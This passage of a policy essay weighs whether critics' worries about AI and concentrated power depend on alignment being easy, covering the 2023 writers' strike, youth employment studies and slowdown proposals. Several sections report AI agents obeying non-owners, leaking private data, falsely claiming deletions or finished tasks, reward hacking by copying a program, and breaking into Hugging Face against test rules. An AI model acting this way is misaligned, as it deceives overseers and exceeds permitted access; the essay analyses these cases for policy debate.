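Taxes can also favor software over workers who do a better job. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *The writers' strike is partly about AI. They're right to worry*, point out that payroll taxes raise the cost of hiring people. If software and a worker cost the same before tax, an employer might therefore choose the software even if it does a slightly worse job.

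### The writers' strike of 2023

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, when AI was still bad at writing scripts. One of them wrote in a Tech Workers Coalition newsletter (2023) that a colleague had asked ChatGPT for an episode of the cartoon *Big Mouth* and got "word chowder." The writer wasn't worried that studios would replace everyone the following year, but still saw "plenty to dread."

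Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one. Matt Nicholas, a writer on the picket line, expected them to generate a script with AI, "however shoddy," and hire people to rewrite it. The Los Angeles Times article *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (2023), which quotes him, adds that many writers thought fixing such a script would take more work than starting from scratch. The studio would save money only because the AI's draft counted as a script.

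The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the writers' union, had asked the studios to agree not to replace writers with AI. They refused and offered annual meetings about technology. After nearly five months on strike, the writers won a contract with much stronger terms, which WGA's *Know Your Rights* sets out:

- AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material."
- A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI script must pay her as the first writer, not at the rewrite rate.
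- Studios can't require writers to use AI, though writers may use it if the studio consents.
- Studios must tell writers when material they hand over comes from AI.
- The union keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts is illegal or breaks the contract.

Under the contract, studios can still generate scripts, but the scripts are much less useful for cutting pay, which means a lower s in the formula. This is a sensible response to the threat the writers described, and it didn't require anyone to predict how good AI would become.

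Screenwriters kept their 2023 AI protections in the next round of bargaining. In April 2026, 90% of voting members approved a new four-year contract, according to Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). The contract also requires studios to notify the union if they license scripts for training commercial AI. But it doesn't guarantee writers any of the licensing money, as Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) notes.

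Few workers can bargain as the screenwriters did, with a strong union and the power to halt much of the industry. The illustrator Molly Crabapple told the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that employers were already replacing artists with "schlock" from an image generator. Freelance illustrators had no comparable contract to renegotiate, so they turned to lawsuits and petitions.

### Are young workers already losing jobs?

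One of the striking writers told Brookings that they had felt like "the canary in the coal mine" (*Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*). In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of AI and employment, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

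They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms they followed grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also risen by 10% (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

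The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from firing them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to do a task for them. Where people use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, which roughly fits the translator's example.

Remote work could explain some of this. New employees learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues and are harder to supervise from a distance, so companies that went remote during the pandemic had a reason to prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this idea in *The Broken Ladder*, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, so researchers who look only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to it.

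When Lambert and Schindler examined remote work and AI separately, each seemed to reduce the junior share of new hires by about the same amount. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. The timing supports this result, since the junior share in all four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

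Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a similar check. Without adjustments, young people's employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work, with a measure Lambert and Schindler had supplied, reduced the gap to 15 points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9. With both adjustments and another for interest rates, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

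The two studies measure different things, which may be why they disagree. Lambert and Schindler look at who gets hired, in data that end in 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at how many young people have jobs. The Stanford gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, when the move to remote work was no longer new. AI is probably responsible for some of it, but nobody can yet say how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

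Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would mainly be evidence that employers are replacing some beginners, which goes further than the critics' claim about threats. That claim predicts lower pay or worse conditions for people who keep their jobs, and the evidence for this is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay hadn't adjusted, which counts against the claim, although their measure leaves out bonuses. Lambert and Schindler cite a study by Azar and colleagues in which starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3% at firms exposed to AI. They also cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

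The employment figures provide almost no information about data work or supervision by software. An American payroll sample doesn't include a data labeler in Nairobi. A driver whose app makes him work faster still counts as employed, and his base pay may be unchanged. Most of the critics' account concerns people who are still working, so the lack of widespread job losses isn't a reason to dismiss it.

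### If AI replaced most labor

The easy-alignment argument is about much more capable AI. In the translator's case, software worth $30 an hour would be enough to push her wage down to the $20 she could earn elsewhere. If the software were worth any more, her employer would make more money without her. And if other employers had equally good software for their own work, she might not find another job at $20 either, which is the loss of bargaining power that the easy-alignment argument predicts.

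On the critics' account, AI can weaken workers without being very capable. Amazon needs only sensors and a scoring system to hurry a driver. A studio can pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite if AI generates a first draft, even a bad one, and the contract lets that draft count. Data work is evidence of AI's limits, since companies would have no reason to pay labelers if their models could learn without them.

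Williams and colleagues do mention full automation. They wrote in 2022 that companies were striving for systems that could do everything people can without being paid, and called this "far from reality." AI has improved enormously since then, but the payroll records show that employers hadn't replaced workers on anything like that scale by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't predict what will happen next.

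For now, some workers can win concessions by striking, as Hollywood writers did in 2023. AI companies still need people to label data, and Kenyan data workers have begun to organize, although any one client can move its work out of the country.

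## Does their worry about power depend on alignment being easy?

The screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 didn't need to know whether future AI would obey the studios, because they were worried about what the studios could do with bad scripts. Much of the critics' case about power is like this. But critics often say that alignment isn't the real problem, and so would anyone who expected alignment to be easy. They could mean any of these:

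- AI will do what its operators want, so the operators are the danger.
- AI has no aims, so the question of whether it will obey doesn't arise.
- AI already serves its owners, and that is the harm.
- AI often fails, and powerful people use it anyway.

Only the claim that AI will do what its operators want is part of the easy-alignment argument. Proof that advanced AI will disobey would refute that claim, but it would hardly trouble someone who thinks AI fails all the time.

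### Does any critic expect AI to obey?

None of the best-known critics seems to base their worry about power on alignment being easy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan come closest, because their "rogue human" needs an AI that is at least somewhat useful to him. They also wrote that the executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement were best placed to gain power and wealth through AI, and that the rules these executives proposed against rogue AI would strengthen their position. But the three never say that AI will reliably follow instructions. Their main point is that rogue humans will come first, which could be true even if later AI turned out to be uncontrollable.

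Melanie Mitchell came closer to expecting easy alignment when she said that a superintelligent system would care about human values, but she was talking about extinction, not corporate power.

People outside the tradition combine these views in other ways. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a manifesto that fears about AI are overstated and that the bigger danger is control by a single entity or government, according to Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. His position resembles that of the critics, though they would presumably include Meta among the companies they worry about. Yoshua Bengio fears both misaligned AI and concentrated power. In WIRED's November feature he described the race between the United States and China and the competition between companies as struggles for dominance, Mediafax reports.

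### Builders without obedient machines

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote in 2023 that the builders of AI are accountable, not the artifacts. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, applied a similar idea to the break-in at Hugging Face. After Bengio described AI agents as willing to cheat and deceive, Dignum replied that calling an agent reckless is a category error, according to The Indian Express article *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. She said an artifact has no purposes "independent of the specification, incentive structure, and testing regime its developers chose." If a system deceives people or tries to preserve itself, she takes that as evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards.

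This is more careful than saying that software has no aims, because it allows for purposes that come from a system's incentives. Incentives can produce purposes nobody intended. For example, OpenAI chose to reward an agent for recreating a program and ended up rewarding it for copying one. Dignum could therefore accept that alignment is extremely hard. She would then have more to blame companies for, since they would be releasing systems they didn't know how to control.

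Others think the question of obedience is irrelevant. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay written after the extinction warnings of autumn 2026, accepts that the warnings are sincere but calls them wrong. It describes AI as an amplifier of existing risks and objects to treating those risks as problems for alignment to solve. Its main example is pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year, but governments largely failed to act on such advice, and even an AI that refused every request for help with a virus wouldn't make up for that failure.

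### AI that already serves its owners

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and companies use "safety" in a very narrow sense. He thinks a system can count as safe if it works as expected, resists hackers and does nothing visibly bad, even while it does harm that its victims can't see. His examples are racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing, and software that sets gig workers' pay to maximize the platform's profit. He objects to the pay software because it is aligned with the platform.

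Another of Deepak P.'s examples makes him harder to classify. Suppose an AI rejects a job applicant for reasons that correlate with her gender or race. He calls this a "harm of misalignment" because the system doesn't reflect the public consensus against discrimination. He means misalignment with the public's values, not with the employer's intentions. An employer who doesn't care about discrimination may be satisfied with the system, but if the employer does care, the system is misaligned in both senses. Either way, he doesn't think alignment is easy, since AI used in hiring is already failing at it by his definition.

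The same worry appears at the end of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper about AI agents that got things wrong. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own computers, storage and email accounts, then let 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to try to break them. Each agent had an owner, but the agents often obeyed other people. One refused to reveal a Social Security number, then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it. Another disabled its own email at the request of someone other than its owner and reported that it had deleted a secret that was still recoverable. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively."

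The agents didn't always give in. One refused a researcher's request to move a file, then warned a second agent, which had complied, that the request looked like manipulation. Even so, nobody could conclude from these results that AI reliably obeys its owner.

Yet the ethics statement that follows the paper's conclusion sounds rather like the easy-alignment argument. It presents "an alternative ethical perspective" on which the most urgent harms come from "deliberate and strategically aligned deployment" of AI by powerful states and companies, not from hypothetical misalignment. But "aligned" here means that the deployment serves the strategy of whoever is behind it, which it can do even if the system makes mistakes. A company might make a fortune by putting agents in every office, even if some of them occasionally forward the wrong email. It is also unclear how many of the paper's 38 contributors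 hold this view, since they present it only as an alternative.

Whittaker also belongs in this group. Her worry about the access AI agents need applies even to a perfectly obedient agent, but it doesn't imply that agents will be obedient.

Still, anyone who says that AI serves its owners is making a modest claim about alignment, that AI mostly does what its owners want. This claim is easy to defend for software with a narrow goal. A delivery platform can see within days whether new pay software has raised its profits, and can drop the software if it hasn't. After a few years, most of the software still in use will serve the platform, even if most of what the platform tried was useless. This selection works only where the owner can see failures, so it gives us very little evidence about whether a far more capable system would obey when nobody could check.

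### AI that fails and stays in use

Deborah Raji co-wrote the fullest account of AI that doesn't work, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). She and her colleagues begin with the claim that "deployed AI systems often do not work," and complain that scholars and policymakers usually assume they do. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed and caused harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals by their faces. Others had engineering faults or broke down in conditions their designers hadn't foreseen, and some sellers misrepresented what their products could do.

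They call the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature," arguing that AI has to work before it can work too well. They say the fear depends on assuming that the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the main challenge is to choose a good one.

If Raji and her co-authors were right about the industry, that is evidence against easy alignment, which makes it an odd reason for reassurance. An industry that can't get AI to carry out a stated objective has an alignment problem, or at least can't rule one out. Most of the systems in their database were too weak to do much else when they missed their objectives. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could break into another company while disregarding the instructions for their test.

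Their cases are more useful for understanding power. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. The British case affected far more people. In 2014 the BBC revealed cheating on an English test that foreign students took for their visas. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for somebody else, and classified about 34,000 of 58,459 tests (58%) as invalid. The Home Office, which runs immigration, lacked the expertise to check these results but started canceling visas. Experts on the two sides gave error rates ranging from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving the accusation.

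Idaho used a formula to limit how much help disabled people could get from Medicaid. Before devising the formula, the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because they contained errors or made no sense. When people appealed, the officials who heard the appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

According to the easy-alignment argument, officials lose the power to refuse when obedient machines replace them. Idaho's officials still had their jobs, and nobody had built an obedient machine, but the officials deferred to a bad formula because they thought it wasn't their place to challenge it. That gave the state much of what it would have gained by replacing them.

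### Suppose alignment is hard

A simple way to test the critics' worry is to assume alignment is hard and see how much of the worry remains. For the easy-alignment argument, multiplying the invented chances of capable AI, alignment and capture gave 8% when the chance of alignment was 80%, and 2% when it was 20%.

The critics are worried about something else, which is wide use of AI by companies and governments that nobody can hold to account. Let W be wide adoption and N be weak accountability. Then the chance of both is

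P(W) × P(N given W).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of wide adoption is 0.9 and the chance of weak accountability, given wide adoption, is 0.6. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and it doesn't change when the chance of alignment falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

The 54% and the 8% are chances of different outcomes, so the higher chance doesn't make the critics' danger bigger than a coup. Ranking the two also requires deciding how bad each outcome would be, and a country where people can't challenge decisions about their benefits is in much better shape than one where a general has used AI to abolish elections.

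The formula also can't show that alignment is irrelevant, because it leaves alignment out. If AI misbehaved badly enough for customers to notice, fewer of them would adopt it. Suppose the chance of wide adoption is 0.9 if AI is aligned but only 0.6 if it isn't. If the chance of alignment is 0.8, the overall chance of adoption is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and multiplying by 0.6 for weak accountability gives about 50%. If the chance of alignment is only 0.2, the result is about 40%.

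| Chance of alignment | Coup through aligned AI | Weak accountability, adoption fixed | Weak accountability, adoption falls if AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 54% | 40% |

The chance of the coup falls by three quarters, while the chance of what the critics fear falls by about a fifth. So their worry can depend on alignment a little without depending on it entirely.

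Hard alignment might even weaken accountability. Dignum objects to companies that portray incidents like the one at Hugging Face as unfortunate but unavoidable. In her view, this makes a controllable business decision look like a technical inevitability. If such excuses worked and raised the chance of weak accountability from 0.6 to 0.8, the 40% in the table would go back up to about 53%. But public failures could also push legislators to act, which would lower that figure.

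### What surveillance and job losses require

Some of the critics' worries depend more on AI working than others do. The worry about market power depends on it least, since Amazon can charge AI companies for its computers no matter what they do with them. The worries about surveillance and the replacement of workers depend on it more.

A government that wants software to read a million messages a day needs it to distinguish protest plans from harmless ones. It can tolerate many mistakes if it only wants to frighten people, but it needs more accuracy to find a particular dissident. It would also have trouble with agents like the ones Shapira and colleagues tested. An agent that forwards a whole email thread to anyone with a plausible request could send an informer's name to the person she informed on.

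Similarly, employers can hold down wages by bluffing about replacing staff with software, but if they dismiss the staff, the software has to do the work. Some of the agents in the experiment reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. A company that relied on those reports would eventually get complaints from its customers.

Both worries therefore depend on AI being fairly reliable at routine tasks. A coup plotter would need much more reliable AI than that, and software could handle routine tasks while alignment remained unsolved. OpenAI's agents were good at hacking and still broke the rules of their test. A model might summarize police reports accurately for years and still be far too untrustworthy to command an army. If alignment turns out to be hard in this way, the worries about surveillance and jobs remain almost as strong. They would weaken a lot only if AI were too erratic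 for ordinary office work.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes one claim that depends on alignment much more. It describes the companies that already control data, computing power and routes to customers as those "in whose hands power would be further concentrated if AGI ever were achieved." This is true only if AGI would work for those companies, or at least not take power for itself. *The AGI Mythology* doesn't defend this assumption, as the easy-alignment argument tries to do, and its only source for the claim is a social media post about how computing power affects capabilities.

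The institute's case depends little on this, since it calls AGI a myth and the passage is mainly about investment. But it is revealing that when the institute briefly imagines AGI succeeding, it imagines the technology serving its owners.

### Can weak AI give anyone much power?

The critics say that AI is faulty and oversold, and also that it gives a few companies dangerous amounts of power. One could object that these claims conflict, because customers would stop paying for AI that doesn't work, and its makers would then lose their influence. On this view, if AI does work well enough to threaten democracy, the critics have been wrong about the technology and should take other claims about powerful AI more seriously.

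Raji and colleagues make a version of this objection against their own side. They borrow Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. One example is the alarm about Cambridge Analytica, a company that supposedly used people's data to sway voters. Its personality scores turned out to be "barely better than chance." Raji and colleagues also note that calls to "democratize" AI, by giving more people the means to build it, assume that AI works. This is awkward for critics who complain that only a few companies can build large AI models, because the complaint makes little sense if the models are useless.

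The best answer is that a company can gain power from AI before the technology works, and sometimes even if it never does. The company can spend its investors' money either way. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of an October 2026 interview, Amba Kak, one of its directors, argues that the public is already paying for a "slow bailout" of AI companies. If she is right, some of the companies' losses will fall on people who never chose to invest.

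Institutions can also become committed to software that doesn't work. Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies to automate its welfare system. Denials of applications rose by 54%, but the governor kept going. The people who lost benefits could not cancel the contract, and the state gained power over them because it could now refuse them faster and with less effort.

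Belief in future AI can shift power too. AI Now cites a widespread feeling in Washington that the government must be dismantled and rebuilt because superintelligent AI may be close. If officials dismiss experienced staff for that reason, whoever remains has fewer people to answer to, even if the AI never arrives. Similarly, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt has dismissed the climate impact of data centers on the grounds that people aren't organized to solve climate change anyway. AI Now summarizes this as a bet that AGI has a better chance of solving it. Anyone who accepts that bet has little reason to limit what AI companies build.

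Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds that technology companies have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. Politicians who believe this myth may defer to the companies even when their products disappoint. Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert is related, because it concerns who gets listened to rather than what AI can do.

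This answer works best where people can't leave. The students accused by the Home Office, for example, couldn't go to another government for their visas. Customers who can judge a product and go elsewhere often do. ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed its AI could replace small businesses' accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Some customers got books full of errors and went back to hiring accountants. The cancer center MD Anderson canceled its contracts for IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without results. Neither company could keep those customers by persuading them that its product worked.

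Even there, the Home Office already had much of the power, since it could cancel visas long before it had any evidence from voice recognition. It used the software's results as a reason to cancel thousands at once, and those results made each decision harder to dispute. This increased its power but didn't give it a new kind. Faulty AI mostly helps people who already run a government department or have a great deal of money.

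Unreliable AI can't let a small group rule without anyone's cooperation, which is what the easy-alignment argument describes. A president whose drones don't fly still needs soldiers, who can refuse. Bluffing about the drones might help him for a few hours, but he couldn't govern a country that way for years. So the critics can explain how unreliable AI strengthens companies and states, but not how it would free a small group from needing other people's cooperation.

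AI is much more capable than it was when Raji and her co-authors collected their cases. This makes it easier for critics to explain where the power comes from, but it also brings them closer to the argument about misalignment, which they don't make. A capable system is worth more to its owner than a weak one only if it does what the owner wants. Critics who come to fear what very capable AI could do for Amazon or the Pentagon will need some view about whether it would do what its owner wants.

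### Where each group of critics stands

Several critics would fit in more than one row of this table, which goes by what they emphasize most.

| Critics | Their main point | What remains if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Bender, Dignum | Builders are responsible for what AI does | All of it, and builders have more to answer for |
| Whittaker, Deepak P., the ethics statement by Shapira and colleagues | AI serves companies and states at other people's expense | Most of it, if AI can still do routine work |
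| Raji and colleagues, Khlaaf | Institutions rely on AI that fails | All of it, and probably more |
| AI Now Institute | AI strengthens companies that were already dominant | Nearly all of it, except the claim about AGI |
| Lazar and colleagues | People will misuse AI before AI can go rogue | Most of it, if people can still use AI for their own ends |

Gebru and Bender's worry about power doesn't depend on alignment being easy, because nothing in their 2023 reply requires AI to be capable or obedient. Bender could also be grouped with Raji, since both think companies sell AI that can't do what they claim. Margaret Mitchell signed the same reply, but her case against fully autonomous agents is nearly the opposite of expecting alignment to be easy.

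Whittaker, Deepak P. and the ethics statement rely on AI being useful to its owners, but only in the ordinary way that a pay-setting program or a camera network is useful. Evidence that companies can't get useful work out of today's AI would therefore count against their arguments, but evidence that superhuman AI would rebel wouldn't.

Raji's and Khlaaf's worries depend least on alignment being easy, because they concern institutions trusting systems that don't work as they should. Khlaaf's fear about AI in nuclear plants would make no sense if she expected the AI to be dependable.

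AI Now's account of market power and most of what it says about workers and the state would still hold if AI turned out to be hard to align. But to defend its claim that AGI would further concentrate power in the same companies, AI Now would have to explain why AGI would stay under their control.

The objection that the worry depends on alignment being easy applies most to Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, because their argument assumes that AI will be useful to people who misuse it before it becomes dangerous by itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that this order isn't guaranteed, since nobody had told them to attack it. But one break-in doesn't show that rogue AI will do more damage than people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, and criminals can use a program to write fraudulent emails even if it doesn't always obey them.

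## Do the two lines of reasoning call for the same policies?

Someone who thinks AI fails all the time and someone who expects it to obey its owners perfectly could support the same law. Both would probably want to protect an engineer who reveals that her company misled an inspector. They would find it harder to agree on whether to build more data centers, or whether the leading AI companies and the government should jointly decide how fast to develop AI.

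### What each side proposes

The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, the last chapter of its 2025 survey of the industry, addresses the power companies and government agencies already have over workers, customers and people on benefits. The institute prefers "bright-line rules," which forbid a practice outright, to rules that make a company follow a procedure. Suppose a delivery company sets each driver's pay by predicting the least he will accept. A procedural rule might require the company to check its software for bias and file a report. AI Now wants to ban the use of surveillance data to set individual wages and prices, which would force the company to stop. An inspector would only need to check what data went into the calculation, without judging whether the result was fair.

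For uses of AI that remain legal, AI Now thinks companies should have to prove that their systems work as claimed and do no harm. Brennan and colleagues also want governments to break up the largest technology companies. The institute relies heavily on organized workers to win such changes. It cites nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, who stopped the introduction of software that their union said underestimated how sick patients were.

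80,000 Hours and Davidson and colleagues mainly want to stop a few people from using much more capable AI to seize power. They would train AI systems to follow the law, inspect them for secret loyalties, and tighten security to prevent tampering. 80,000 Hours would also give bodies such as Congress access to the best models, so that no company or agency gets far ahead of the rest. Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person to command enough of it to stage a coup.

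| | AI Now | 80,000 Hours, Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Companies and agencies dominating people now | A small group taking or keeping power later |
| Main remedies | Bans on harmful uses, antitrust, union contracts | Law-following AI, checks for secret loyalties, wider access |
| Outside audits | Wary, because audits have often helped industry leaders | Strongly in favor |
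| Data centers | Fewer, with local moratoriums | Some in democracies outside the United States |
| Who should act | Unions, voters, states and cities | Mostly specialists in companies and governments |

The last row reflects a difference in strategy. AI Now wants a mass movement, but 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly. It worries that publicity could prompt ambitious people to try to seize power, or start a scramble in which everyone tries to do so before someone else does. It also suggests using the less provocative phrase "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". This caution makes sense for a detailed account of how to take over an army, but much less for faulty benefits software, because the people harmed by the software can't challenge it until somebody tells them about it.

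### Measures that would help with both

Whistleblower protections are probably the easiest policy for both sides to support. 80,000 Hours wants them because they would make it harder for insiders to conspire or for executives to silence employees. The AI Now Institute wants the well-paid people who build AI to use their position to hold companies to account, which is difficult if the company can fire them. It cites a report that Tesla fired at least one employee after a letter asking Elon Musk to resign.

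Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. Such laws would not protect an engineer who reveals that her company's legal pay software is driving down wages, and they might not protect one who reveals that only three executives can use the company's best model. Both sides therefore have reason to want broader protection.

Outside audits are less clearly a shared measure, because AI Now says that auditing and risk assessment have often given industry leaders more power, and that they work only if regulators have the staff to enforce them. Audits could strengthen a large company if it hires its own auditor and chooses what the auditor may look at. The certificate would then mostly help the company sell its product, and a small competitor might not be able to afford one.

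OpenAI limited what investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could study, which supports some of this distrust. In NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that works on securing advanced AI, said that everyone was relying on developers to investigate themselves thoroughly and report honestly, and that developers were doing neither. California requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but OpenAI's didn't meet the law's threshold.

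Auditors with a legal right of access, whom the company can't choose or dismiss, would answer much of AI Now's objection. They would still have to decide what to look for, because a model could pass an inspection for secret loyalties and fail one for injustice, or the reverse. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty has to examine the model and its training data, while one checking whether a benefits system is unjust has to see who lost their payments and how many of them won on appeal.

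The two sides also share an interest in keeping people in jobs where they can refuse an order, though neither emphasizes it. A union in Pennsylvania negotiated an agreement under which a board of state employees oversees how the government uses generative AI, with human involvement at every step. AI Now values this as protection for workers and the public. The easy-alignment argument begins with AI replacing the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a ruler needs, so a contract that keeps caseworkers in their jobs also makes a power grab a little harder, though 80,000 Hours doesn't include union contracts in its list of interventions.

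Unions wouldn't help with the army, since American law bars soldiers from joining them. A rule that officers must check what AI recommends could serve both purposes there. In February 2026 an American strike on a school in Iran killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation named overreliance on AI for choosing targets as one of the causes, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Mamdani criticó la inacción federal en inteligencia artificial* (2026). An officer with the time and authority to reject a target might catch a mistake like that, and might also refuse to attack a parliament.

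### Should anyone build more data centers?

AI Now encourages communities to resist new data centers, which use a lot of electricity and water and often bring few permanent jobs. It points out that local protests led to pauses in the Netherlands and Chile, and that a citizens' group in Indiana has called for a moratorium on the largest centers. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, suggests building data centers in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries have the power to run AI systems.

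A moratorium might even work against AI Now's own aims. Brennan and colleagues argue that cloud companies benefit when computing power is scarce, and a ban on new data centers would make it scarcer. Amazon could charge more for the computers it already has, and new competitors couldn't build their own data centers. This is a serious problem if the moratorium is meant to weaken the largest companies, but less of one if a town just wants to avoid higher electricity bills and fumes from gas turbines.

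The moratorium has become one of the critics' most popular causes. On October 19, 2026, AI Now and the media organization More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly at Webster Hall in Manhattan. Speakers included Lina Khan, the former antitrust chief, and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. At the event, Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of the press coverage. He had already banned AI from the city's elementary and middle schools. In TechRadar's *Nothing has to be*, he complained that people talk as if only AI's developers could regulate it, and called this an attempt to escape accountability without hurting the companies' stock market value.

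After the midterm elections in November, Brian Merchant, AI Now's journalist in residence, wrote in a headline for his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, that Americans had voted down "data centers, AI and oligarchy." That is the critics' own reading of the results. But someone who votes against a data center may be worried about her electricity bill and have no opinion about oligarchy.

### A slowdown run by the leading companies

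The two lines of reasoning are hardest to reconcile over the slowdown that people in the industry called for in 2026. Three documents are involved:

- *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter organized by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced development. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and move too fast for anyone to control.
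- Amodei's September essay urged companies and governments to "pace the frontier." It also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and he said Anthropic would take that step alone. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
- The White House accord, which Trump and several chief executives signed later that month, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary.

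The letter and the essay responded to the danger of losing control of AI, so they belong more to the debate about misalignment than to the easy-alignment argument. The accord doesn't amount to a slowdown, since it leaves each company to police itself.

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) objects that the letter *Pacing the Frontier* would leave ownership unchanged. It argues that a few companies would still own the most powerful systems and would become indispensable in defining AI's dangers and writing the rules against them. Truthout makes the same complaint about a letter with a seemingly opposite aim, a call for wider use of models that anyone can download, which Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta helped launch four days earlier. Truthout argues that both letters assume AI development will continue, the public will help pay for it,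 and private companies will stay in charge.

The obvious reply is that a slowdown limits companies too. They would have to delay products and let inspectors in, which is more than most laws now require of them. But companies can also profit from slowing down together. Suppose two companies each spend $30 billion a year training new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. If only one of them halves its spending, it falls behind. If both do, neither loses customers to the other, and each saves $15 billion. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making deals like this. (These figures are invented.)

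A long slowdown would also hurt the companies. It would disappoint Anthropic's new shareholders, for example, who presumably expect very fast growth. So the reply to Truthout is stronger for a slowdown of years than for one of a few months. It still doesn't answer the objection about ownership, because a company can accept strict limits on its next model and keep using its current ones to set wages or screen benefit claims.

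Suppose the leading companies and the White House agree that nobody will release a more powerful model for a year. AI Now would ask what happens to people during that year. Everything it objects to today would continue. Software would still set drivers' pay and flag benefits claimants for suspected fraud, and the companies that made it would have a year without stronger competitors.

Someone worried about a coup would ask who can still use the models the agreement bans from release. If companies can still train them and use them internally, their executives will have far better AI than Congress, the courts or the public, which is close to the situation Davidson and colleagues warn about. The agreement would be much safer if it also stopped companies from training such models, because the gap would stop growing and auditors would have time to improve their methods. The White House might be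 a danger too. As 80,000 Hours points out, closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but can make it easier for officials.

The two sides have different reasons for distrusting this agreement, but some changes would make it more acceptable to both. Congress could set the limit by law, apply it to models that companies use internally, and have inspectors report to legislators and courts as well as to the president. It could also ban the most harmful uses of existing AI. The companies would then have less say over the rules, though their ownership would not change. These changes would be much harder to achieve than a voluntary accord.

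### How little the two literatures meet

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, which one might expect to be more common when their proposals overlap this much. The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled one on military AI by Khlaaf and colleagues. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists for safety and ethics, followed by a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject. Only 9.5% of these used keywords from both lists.

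They then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the few links between the fields.

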